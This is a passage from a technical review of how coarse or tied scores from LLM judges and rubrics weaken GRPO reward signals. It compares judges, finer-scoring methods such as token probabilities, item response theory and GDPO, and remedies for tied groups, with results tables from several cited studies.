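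The results also depend on how hard the answers are to tell apart. The main analysis left out the dataset's fifth answer to each prompt, which was deliberately unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%. A coarse judge may therefore work well for GRPO while the policy still makes gross mistakes, but much less well once all the policy's answers are decent.

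### Differences between judges

Landesberg also ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The table adds GPT-5's results on the full 5,000.

| Judge | Tied pairs | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
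| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 (5,000 prompts) | 66.5% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 21.0% |

GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, tied about a quarter of the pairs, so heavy ties are evidently avoidable. A judge's usefulness also depends on its accuracy when it doesn't tie a pair. Claude Sonnet 4 tied slightly more pairs than Gemini 2.5 Flash but had twice its recovery, because it was right more often on the pairs it separated.

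In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among newer models. They built pairs of conversations about reference documents and planted a single flaw in one conversation of each pair, such as a contradiction of an earlier turn. Twenty-one judges then scored the conversations in 100 pairs from 1 to 10, one conversation at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversation more than 4 points higher than the flawed one on average, while the three weakest judges gave an average gap of less than 1 point. With whole-number scores, an average gap below 1 means that some flawed conversations scored as high as their sound counterparts, or higher.

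The same judges also compared the conversations directly. The judges' ranking on this test correlated at 0.809 with their ranking on separate scoring, so a judge's skill at comparing answers is only a rough guide to its skill at scoring them one by one.

### Whether GPT-5 can tell the tied answers apart

Two answers may get the same score because the judge cannot detect which is better, or because it can but its score does not show the difference. The first problem requires a different judge, while the second might be fixed by asking the judge a different question or reading its reply in a different way.

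To separate the two explanations, Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers side by side and asked which was better, allowing a tie only if they were indistinguishable. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. On the 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally although their labels differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% where the labels were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many answers it had scored the same.

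Landesberg cautions that the 7,000 pairs include 500 easy controls, which inflate recovery by setting an ordinary answer against the deliberately unhelpful one. These controls probably have little effect on the 78.5%, because GPT-5 would seldom have given such unequal answers the same score. Landesberg also notes that choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. When Landesberg pooled the available comparisons to rank four answers, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any prompt had a complete set of comparisons.

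In a stricter test, with all six comparisons for every prompt, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores, on 100 prompts. GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores, on 40 prompts, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. The 79.8% is so far above the 21.0% of the main audit that the 40 prompts can hardly be typical. Still, the test gives no support to the idea that comparisons always rank a group better. (Training on comparisons raises further problems, which a later case takes up.)

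Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 levels, but this removed almost no detail because GPT-5 was already using about 20 values. Ties and recovery therefore barely changed, though Landesberg takes this as a sign that coarse scoring is not the whole problem. In a more informative calculation, Landesberg held the judge's noise constant and varied only the number of levels. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Using 20 levels would therefore reduce recovery only slightly if the judge spread its scores across them.

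A judge that sees two answers side by side may detect an omission that it would miss when reading either alone. GPT-5's success in the side-by-side test therefore doesn't prove that it had detected the difference while scoring and that rounding then removed it from the score.

Repeated scoring tests this more directly, because the judge still reads one answer at a time. Landesberg averaged five scores for each answer on 500 prompts. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The single score evidently lacked some information, but much less than the drop in ties might suggest.

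Breaking ties can make a ranking worse. When Landesberg adjusted the other five judges' scores using each answer's length, many ties disappeared and recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average. But on pairs with different scores, agreement with the labels about which answer was better fell by 3.7 points.

### Finer scores from token probabilities

Reading the judge's uncertainty from a single reply requires fewer calls than scoring an answer repeatedly. At temperature 0 the judge writes only its most likely score, and that score doesn't show the probabilities of the others. Suppose a judge gives a score of 7 a probability of 60% for each of two answers, but puts the remaining 40% on 8 for the first and on 6 for the second. It writes 7 for both, but the expected score (the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability) is 7.4 for the first and 6.6 for the second.

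Kwok, Li and colleagues tested this method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). In one example, a judge scored a better and a worse attempt at the same task 100 times on a scale from 1 to 5. The written scores tied in 88 runs. Expected scores on the same scale never tied, but they favoured the worse attempt in 31 runs and the better one in 69. With 20 levels instead of five, the better attempt scored higher in 77 runs. The token probabilities therefore contained information that the written scores had lost. Over a larger set of comparisons, written scores tied 26.7% of the time, or 5.5% when the researchers averaged 16 evaluations, while expected scores never tied.

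*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a broader test, counting how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons, including cases where it scored two answers the same but preferred one when comparing them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and a five-point scale, 23.32% of pairs conflicted. Using expected scores lowered this to 17.08%, using a 100-point scale lowered it to 17.94%, and doing both lowered it to 14.89%. For GPT-4o, doing both reduced conflicts from 27.95% to 22.60%. Most of the conflicts remained, so some must come from inconsistency in the judge rather than from rounding.

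Wang and colleagues also ran a small training experiment, using direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO. When they selected training pairs by expected score on the 100-point scale, the trained models won 20.52% of length-adjusted comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.54% for Qwen2.5-7B. With written scores on the five-point scale, the figures were 19.13% and 16.82%. The gains are modest, and the experiment changed both the scale and the method of reading the score at the same time.

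A wider scale is not always better. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, with small judges on several datasets. Expected scores usually matched human rankings better than the single most likely score did. But each range was best in at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset, so a developer needs to test the judge on the task before choosing a scale.

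The method also works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of the tokens that mean "yes" by the combined probability of those that mean "yes" or "no". In a rubric, this would give each criterion a fractional score, so totals would seldom tie exactly. However, it requires access to the probabilities, and the commercial service examined in that paper returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens. A judge that reasons at length before scoring may also put nearly all the probability on one number by the time it writes the score, leaving little uncertainty to measure.

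GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would amplify even tiny gaps between expected scores, so it matters whether those gaps reflect quality. Landesberg's check of token probabilities on 490 direct comparisons gives some reason to doubt that they do. When the average probability that answer A was better was 98%, A was better only 61% of the time. In the middle of the range, a higher probability didn't even mean that A was better more often. A was better in 57% of cases with an average probability of 31%, but in only 36% of cases with an average of 69%. Few pairs fell in that middle range, so these last two percentages are rough.

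## True-or-false verdicts compared with a 0-to-10 scale

The most direct test of whether coarse verdicts make training worse is a September 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues at ShanghaiTech University. They used a judge's verdicts to train policies with GRPO and varied how finely the judge could grade. Landesberg, by contrast, measured ties on fixed answers and did not train a model.

The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on about 17,000 medical questions or about 16,000 scientific ones. Each question had its own rubric. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge checked each answer against one criterion at a time. In one version the judge replied true or false, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, a stronger open model from OpenAI.

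GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model not used in training, graded the trained policies' answers to new questions. The medical policies, which were trained on RaR-Medicine, answered 500 held-out questions from that collection and the questions in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The science policies answered 500 held-out questions from RaR-Science and questions from ResearchQA, which covers 75 academic fields.

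Zhang and colleagues tracked the share of tied pairs, averaged over groups, and the share of tied groups. In their example, six of eight answers receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, so 53.6% of the pairs tie. GRPO gives each of the six top-scoring answers an advantage of +0.47, the answer that scored 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the answer that scored 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy mostly learns to avoid the answer that scored 0, and learns nothing about which of the six is best.

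Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of tied groups in seven of them. Their effect on test scores was less consistent. The table gives each score in percent, with true-or-false verdicts first and ratings second.

| Policy | Judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0 / 13.9 | 26.6 / 25.5 | 37.1 / 40.0 | 30.2 / 33.3 |
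| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 15.8 / 16.4 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 / 25.2 | 31.3 / 31.5 | 55.8 / 55.5 | 51.6 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1 / 26.9 | 32.1 / 32.6 | 55.7 / 58.9 | 52.2 / 52.0 |

Ratings had the higher mean in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They did so in seven of the eight with the stronger judge and three of the eight with the weaker one. If the format made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, ratings would have the higher mean in ten or more comparisons about 23% of the time. The average gain from using ratings was 0.7 percentage points overall, with a gain of 1.1 points for the stronger judge and about a third of a point for the weaker one.

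Many of the gaps are also small beside the variation between repeated runs. The gain of 2.9 points on ResearchQA in the first row, for example, comes with a standard deviation of 7.1 points among the runs with ratings. In only five comparisons is the gap larger than the two standard deviations added together. Four of those favour ratings and one favours true-or-false verdicts. The 16 comparisons aren't independent either, because the same medical policies took both medical tests and the same science policies took both science tests. This is modest evidence that ratings help when the judge is capable, and there is little sign that they help when it is weak. (In a later case, a four-point scale trained a better policy than a ten-point one.)

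With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, 0-to-10 ratings did better than true-or-false verdicts on three of four tests, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and worse on the fourth, by 1.0. These figures use the best score from any checkpoint, with no measure of variation between runs.

Greater accuracy doesn't explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' judgements with those of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, although training on the ratings usually produced better policies. The weaker judge's ratings were more accurate than its verdicts in three settings, but training on them usually produced worse policies. Accuracy is hard to compare between the two formats because a rating one point away from the reference counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true-or-false verdict gets no credit. The same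 partial credit makes ratings look more repeatable. If a judge gives the same answer a 7 and then an 8, its ratings count as 90% consistent.

### Whether ties explain the results

With true-or-false verdicts on one criterion at a time, only 2.6% to 8.4% of groups were fully tied and so produced no update. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help by separating answers that these verdicts treat as equal, so that more groups produce an update, but ratings could have restored an update to at most about one group in twelve. Any larger benefit would have to come from the other groups, where some pairs of answers still tied. Overall, 26% to 38% of pairs tied, compared with two-thirds when GPT-5 gave each answer one overall score, though on different questions.

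Other changes to the judge's instructions affected the tie rates much more, so they are a better test of the explanation. In the standard version, the judge wrote a short critique of the answer and then a true-or-false verdict. The table shows the results of changing one part of that procedure, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy in every row.

| Change | Judge and subject | Tied pairs | Tied groups | Test scores |
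|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict before critique | Qwen2.5-3B, science | 26.3% → 33.6% | 2.6% → 5.9% | 55.8 → 57.2; 51.6 → 52.8 |
| All criteria in one call | Qwen2.5-3B, science | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 55.8 → 54.7; 51.6 → 49.4 |
| No critique | GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 34.8% → 69.4% | 6.2% → 38.8% | 26.1 → 26.2; 32.1 → 32.3 |

The clearest counterexample is asking for the verdict before the critique. With the weaker judge, this raised both tie measures for both policies and both subjects, yet the mean score rose on all eight tests. Zhang and colleagues think a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then make its verdict match. If so, giving the verdict first made the verdicts more accurate, which more than made up for the extra ties.

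This finding also complicates the main comparison, which probably changed the order as well as the scale. The rating instructions put the score before the explanation, while the standard true-or-false instructions put the explanation first. When the true-or-false verdict also comes first, the results differ more sharply between the two judges. With the weaker judge, true-or-false verdicts did better on all eight tests, by 1.5 points on average. With the stronger judge, ratings did better on seven of eight, by 1.1 points on average. A small judge may be able to detect whether an answer meets a criterion but not measure how fully, in which case its ratings add more noise than information.

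Judging all the criteria in one call caused more ties and lowered scores by 1.1 and 2.2 points, as the explanation predicts. A third of the groups produced no signal from their rewards. But this change also made the judge worse. The weaker judge answered "true" more often, especially for criteria early or midway through the list, and accuracy fell in seven of the eight settings. A lenient judge also creates ties by passing every answer, so the effects of the ties and the errors are hard to separate. The largest fall on a medical test, from 26.6% to 23.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on RaR-Medicine, came with hardly any rise in tied groups (from 7.3% to 8.3%), so that fall, at least, probably came from the errors.

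When GPT-OSS-20B wrote no critique, more than a third of Qwen3-1.7B's medical groups tied, but the policy's test scores barely changed. This is weak evidence that the policy lost a third of its updates with little effect, because the tie rates come from steps 1 to 80 of a single run, whereas the test scores are averages over several runs. That run may have been unusual, since with the same judge, instructions and questions but the other policy, only 4.4% of groups tied, the same share as with a critique.

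None of this shows whether either format narrowed the range of answers, because the researchers didn't measure the trained policies' diversity. They did have a judge score up to 40 answers from an untrained model and choose the best, which raised the average test score by 17.2 points over a single answer. The model's samples therefore included answers far better than its usual ones. Running the same test on policies trained with each format would show how much of that range remained after training.

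### How adding up criteria creates ties

Two answers can tie because they get the same verdict on every criterion or, as in the example of the feverish infant, because different verdicts add up to the same total. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, includes an example that allows many ties of the second kind. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. An answer earns 5 points for the correct formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, and 4, 3, 3 and 2 points for other criteria, and it loses 1 point for a common fault.

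Seven true-or-false verdicts can form 128 patterns, but these weights produce only 24 different totals. Equal weights would produce only eight totals, or 71 if the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10.

A rubric can still produce more reward levels than a single true-or-false verdict. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument and acknowledge that some totals will coincide. They identify a second benefit: if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, they partly cancel out. The number of equally weighted criteria that would cancel errors equally well is

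M = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

where w_j is the weight of criterion j. For the six positive weights in the bicarbonate rubric, M is 22² / 88, or 5.5, so the variance of the error in the total is 5.5 times smaller than for a single criterion. Errors that the criteria share, such as a general preference for long answers, don't cancel.

Within a group, though, answers usually get far fewer different totals than the rubric allows. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that between 52% and 81% of the criteria received the same verdict for every answer in the group, across four datasets and three policies. If the judge gives every answer the same verdict on four of seven criteria, the other three can separate the answers into at most eight patterns of verdicts.

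### Rewards that depend on which criteria an answer meets

Yazdani and colleagues replace the points total with an estimate from item response theory, which examiners use to infer a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each answer has an unknown quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. The probability that an answer meets criterion j is

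P_j = Φ( a_j (z − b_j) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the answer's quality matches the criterion's difficulty. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the program updates that network as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, combined with a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around 0.

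Suppose two criteria carry equal points and both have a discrimination of 1, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other a difficulty of 2. If the prior has a variance of 1, an answer that meets only the easy criterion gets a reward of about 0.43 and an answer that meets only the hard one gets about 0.62, although both would have the same points total.

The method gives extra credit for difficult criteria but ignores the rubric's points for each criterion. If a safety warning is an easy criterion that nearly every answer meets, an answer that omits the warning but makes a rare observation could score higher than one that does the reverse, even if the rubric's author cared most about the warning. The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful if a rubric asks for both brevity and completeness.

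In groups of eight, the method reduced tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on one medical dataset and from 20.6% to 19.1% on a scientific one. It can separate almost any two answers with different verdicts, so the remaining ties presumably come from answers with identical verdicts. If so, adding up points caused more than a third of the medical ties but only about 7% of the scientific ones. Breaking the remaining ties would require finer grading by the judge or more criteria in the rubric, because no formula for combining verdicts can separate answers whose verdicts are identical.

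Yazdani and colleagues then trained policies with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria with the new rewards than with points totals, Qwen3.5-2B met 0.2 percentage points fewer, and Llama-3.1-8B met 0.1 more. They trained each policy only once per condition, so the 1.7-point gain may be due to chance. The method also changes the spacing between answers that weren't tied, so even a real gain would not come from breaking ties alone.

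They also tested how many verdicts GRPO needs. Judging only a random half of the criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points when the reward was a points total. That loss is consistent with fewer reward levels lowering the score, but it also reflects missing information about the answers. When the program chose the half predicted to be most informative and used item-response rewards, the score stayed within 0.1 points of the score for GRPO with the full rubric.

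### Normalising each criterion before adding

Another remedy changes the order of the calculation. GRPO adds up the rewards and then standardises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardise each reward within the group first, add the results, and then rescale them across the whole batch. (GDPO stands for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation.)

Suppose that each of four answers meets one of three equally weighted criteria. A and B meet the first, C the second and D the third. Their totals are equal, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Under GDPO, A and B gain 1 each on the first criterion, while C gains 1.73 on the second and D the same on the third, because only one answer meets each of those criteria. Before the final rescaling, the gains and losses across all three criteria add up to −0.15 each for A and B, and +0.15 each for C and D.

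If a share p of the group meets a criterion, GDPO credits each of those answers with √((1 − p)/p). This is 1 if half the group meets the criterion and 2.65 if only one answer in eight does. GDPO therefore gives more credit for strengths that are rare in the group, which might help exploration. But if the judge passes only one answer in eight and is wrong about it, that answer also gets 2.65.

GDPO doesn't break every tie. If every answer in a group meets exactly one of two equally weighted criteria, the totals are equal and the advantages are still zero. For example, when two of three answers meet only the first criterion and the third meets only the second, the first criterion contributes 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the second contributes the opposite, so the sums are zero. Liu and colleagues describe these three answers and state that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages, which is incorrect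 when the weights are equal.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with automatic rules instead of a judge. In their experiments, more distinct advantages did not reliably produce a better policy. On a task that required correctly formatted requests to software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. They also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. This keeps more distinct advantages than ordinary GRPO, but accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the required format. In a coding task with three rewards, GDPO and GRPO had similar pass rates, though GDPO's programs had slightly fewer bugs.

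Other developers have since combined GDPO with judges. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that improves prompts for image generators, with a vision-language model scoring the images on separate points. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a judge with four rewards, one of which, for correct format, levelled off after about 50 steps. Once every answer gets the same score on one part of the reward, that part stops contributing to the advantages, and fixed weights can't shift the emphasis to the other parts. *JudgePanel* therefore adjusts the weights during training.

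### One rating for a whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had earlier compared a sum of verdicts with a single rating. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, a program added up true-or-false verdicts on each criterion. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. In a third, the judge gave a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

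The single rating based on the rubric gave the best results overall, even though it can take only ten values, fewer than most weighted rubrics allow. On HealthBench, training with it gave a score up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with the rating without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues didn't count ties, so it's unknown whether the single rating or the weighted sum of verdicts produced more. They suspect that fixed weights make the sum brittle.

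Giving the judge a reference answer or a rubric made a large difference even when the scale stayed the same. In a separate set of runs trained on HealthBench questions, the policy scored 23.9% when the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 with no further guidance, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric that another model had written from the reference answer. The 12-point gain is far larger than the average gain of 0.7 points that Zhang and colleagues found for a finer scale, though the policies and judges differ. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which may favour policies trained with one.

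Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) provide a second comparison in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a single overall rating or fixed rubrics of true-or-false criteria. On general questions, the policy scored 58.8% with the single rating, 58.8% with rubrics written by a model and 61.0% with rubrics written by people. On expert questions in science and mathematics, the scores were 36.7%, 37.1% and 39.2%. Both kinds of rubric used true-or-false verdicts, so the human ones probably did better because their criteria were better. The comparison with the single rating is harder to interpret, because o3-mini gave the ratings and GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against the rubrics.

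## Medical answers that all fail, and trained models whose answers all pass

In the ShanghaiTech experiments, fewer than one group in ten tied completely when the judge gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion separately. Tied groups become much more common when nearly every answer gets the lowest possible score, or the highest. Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and each answer to a given prompt passes with probability p, independently of the others. A group of eight ties if all its answers pass or all fail, and the probability of this is

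p^8 + (1 − p)^8

The probability of a tie is about 1% when p is 0.5, 17% at 0.8, 43% at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. The formula is symmetrical, so the probability is also 92% when only one answer in a hundred passes.

Many groups can tie even when the average pass rate looks ideal. If p is 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, the average is 50%, but 92% of the groups tie. When p varies between prompts, the share of tied groups is always higher than the formula gives for the average p.

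Adding levels to the scale doesn't help if the judge keeps giving the same score. In a group of eight answers, the probability that all the scores tie is the sum of the eighth powers of the levels' probabilities. A judge that gives full marks 99% of the time still ties 92% of groups, however many lower scores the scale allows. Increasing the group size to 64 reduces this to 53%, but the policy must then write eight times as many answers and the judge must score them.

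### Heart questions and a reward for perfection

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) provide an extreme example of scores at the bottom of the scale in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-14B on heart-related questions from RaR-Medicine, and GPT-OSS-120B judged whether each answer met each criterion. At each of the 1,000 training steps, the policy wrote six answers to one question. The researchers then applied eight reward formulas to the judge's verdicts on those 6,000 answers.

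A pass-or-fail formula, which credited only perfect results, gave 21 answers, or 0.35%, a non-zero score. Those answers came from at most 21 groups, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have tied at zero. Answers that earned 88%, 89% and 92% of the rubric's points scored zero. Partial-credit formulas gave 62.2% of the answers a non-zero score. The pass-or-fail formula discarded differences between answers that the judge's verdicts had captured.

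Even with credit proportional to the points earned, the average reward was only 3.7 out of 20. The judge's instructions may partly explain the low score. They present the criterion as the "correct answer", and the judge must reply "no" if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity. These instructions suit a question with one exact answer better than a criterion for a long medical reply.

The researchers never trained a model with the pass-or-fail reward, so the study doesn't show how it would have affected the final model. They instead trained models with several graded rewards and tested them on 500 heart-related questions from HealthBench. Their two preferred formulas raised accuracy from 36.2% to 49.8% and 50.2%. A weighted sum of verdicts in the style of Gunjal and colleagues reached 39.6%, and a single rating for the whole rubric reached 41.2%. The weighted sum and the preferred formulas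 all give partial credit, so partial credit can't explain the gap of about ten points between them. Another formula, "Neural", gave every answer a non-zero reward, but the resulting model was not significantly better than the one before GRPO.

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute some of the gain to a bonus for questions with long rubrics. In the formula that scored 50.2%, the bonus multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the number of criteria. That factor is the same for all six answers to a question, so it disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Longer answers are a more likely explanation. The two best models took almost 10 seconds per answer, against about 6 for the others trained with GRPO, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The evaluation also used the same judge as the training, which may have favoured models that had learned what it accepts.

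### Research reports with full marks

Scores can also cluster near the maximum. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) met both problems in *QUEST* while training open models to search the web and write research reports. In early trials, a judge marked each criterion in a rubric as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). About half of the overall scores were close to the maximum of 1. The researchers suspect that the judge was generous because it had no other report to compare with.

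They then had a stronger teacher model write a report on each question and asked the judge whether the policy's report won, tied or lost against it. The policy was still much weaker than the teacher, so the judge nearly always answered "lose", and the scores, which had clustered at the top of the scale, now clustered near zero.

In the version they adopted, the judge reads both reports and rates each of them from 0 to 10 on every criterion. If the weighted totals are J for the policy's report and J_ref for the reference report, the score is

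J / (J + J_ref)

which is 0.5 when the two are equally good. For reinforcement learning, the program converts this into five levels. A score of at least 0.5 earns 1, the next three bands (each 0.025 wide) earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and anything below 0.425 earns 0. The steps cover reports whose totals are between about 74% and 100% of the reference report's. The reward is still coarse, but its levels are packed into a narrow range, presumably the one where most of the policy's reports fell. A separate check of the citations also breaks some ties, since it can add up to a third to any reward above zero.

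Xie and colleagues don't report final results for policies trained with the two rejected methods. A high share of full marks also doesn't by itself mean that many groups tie. If half of all reports got full marks at random, only 0.4% of groups of eight would have full marks for every report. That percentage would be far higher if the full marks were concentrated on particular questions.

### Adding a constant score to another reward

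Developers often add a judge's score to a reward from another source, such as software tests. *Correct Is Not Enough* shows in a lemma that the judge's score cancels out if it is the same for every answer in the group. For example, if four programs score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the tests and the judge adds 0.9 to each, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, with or without the judge.

The lemma covers addition only, but TraceLift, the training method that the same paper introduces, also uses multiplication. The policy writes a plan, and a second model, which training doesn't change, uses the plan to write a program. Half of the reward is the program's test result. The other half is the judge's quality score for the plan multiplied by the plan's uplift, which is how much it raises the second model's success rate. If the quality score is always 1, the uplift still ranks the plans, but their quality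 as reasoning no longer matters.

This nearly happened when the researchers used an ordinary judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the quality score. It gave full marks to 573 of 600 plans, and the resulting system solved 51.5% of coding problems. Rewarding test results alone gave 52.3%, so adding this judge's score brought no benefit. With a scoring model trained on good and flawed plans for the same problems, the system solved 54.9%.

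### Ties among answers that score above 0.8

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted tied groups during judge-scored training and recorded the scores at which they tied. They used GRPO to train one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer prompts and to write a rubric for each prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, uses the rubric to score the answers. The researchers use the term "advantage collapse", from a 2026 paper by Xixiang He and colleagues, for a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero.

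In the first experiment, training switched between the two roles on a fixed schedule. On a set of 100 prompts, 32% of groups tied after 200 steps, between 27% and 29% at the next three checkpoints, and 44% after 1,000 steps. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's average score on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. The late jump in ties was measured on only 100 groups. It also coincided with a drop from 95% to 82% in the share of rubrics that the program could parse, so faulty rubrics may account for some of it.

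The researchers then trained a model with their own method, described below, and examined 32,653 groups, of which 24.5% tied. Every answer scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2% of them. Across all groups, tied or not, every answer scored at least 0.8 in three-quarters. About 31% of those high-scoring groups tied, compared with under 5% of the others.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to satisfy every criterion, so the rubrics could no longer separate its answers. This doesn't follow from the scores alone, because near-copies of one good answer would also tie. Their method measures how similar the answers in a group are, but they don't report how many tied groups consisted of near-copies.

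### What the policy learns from a tied group

In a tied group, only the KL penalty can still move the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined such cases in training with automatically checked answers. The researchers sampled 512 answers to each mathematics problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and concluded that the KL penalty dominates the update on problems where all the answers got the same reward.

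The KL penalty's pull back towards the reference model is usually weak. Suppose the policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while the reference model gives each 50%. If A scored 1 and B scored 0, the reward would push A's logit up by 0.30. If both answers score the same, only the penalty acts, and it pushes A's logit down by about 0.2β, which is 0.008 when β is 0.04 and 0.0002 when β is 0.001, the value that Chen and colleagues used. The pull is zero while the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two move apart. In *QUEST*, where training had no KL penalty, a tied group had no influence.

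Tied groups also weaken the signal from the rest of the batch. If 16 of 64 groups tie and the program averages over all 64, the reward's contribution shrinks by a quarter, although common optimisers partly compensate by rescaling their steps. Xixiang He and colleagues found that advantage collapse strongly predicts stalled training. However, the ties may not be the cause, because once a policy has mastered its training prompts, its answers will often tie and it will stop improving.

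If one answer passes in a group that otherwise fails, it breaks the tie at the bottom of the scale, but the policy may learn the wrong thing from it. In the study of sample difficulty, the researchers also trained models on one mathematics problem at a time. The effects were fairly stable for problems that the model could already solve at least occasionally. Of the problems that it had failed in all eight attempts, some improved its accuracy on other problems, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below its level before training. The rewarded answers to the harmful problems were often flawed. One, for example, gave the right number with no reasoning.

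### Discarding tied groups or rescuing them

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards tied groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full. If a share t of groups tie, filling a batch takes 1/(1 − t) times as many groups, or 1.8 times as many when 44% tie and 13 times as many when 92% do. Ties can be detected only after the policy has written all of a group's answers and the judge has scored them, so discarding the group saves none of that computation. A coarse judge may also give the same score to answers of very different quality, and dynamic sampling discards those groups too.

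In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared discarding tied groups with rescuing them. They trained models to answer questions by searching the web, with a basic reward that measures how many words the final answer shares with a reference answer. That reward uses no judge, but 41% to 48% of groups still tied, mostly because their answers were all right or all wrong.

ARBOR separates them by judging the searches that led to the answers. A larger model, Qwen3-Plus, compares successful searches with failed ones and writes general rubrics for what distinguishes them, such as how precisely the queries specify the target. The program keeps the rubrics whose scores vary within a group and agree with the basic reward, and reuses them on other questions. A judge compares pairs of searches using two of these rubrics at a time, and the program adds a tenth of the resulting score to the basic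 reward.

| Policy | Tied groups, basic reward | Tied groups, ARBOR | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, DAPO | Accuracy, ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% | 56.7% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 62.8% |

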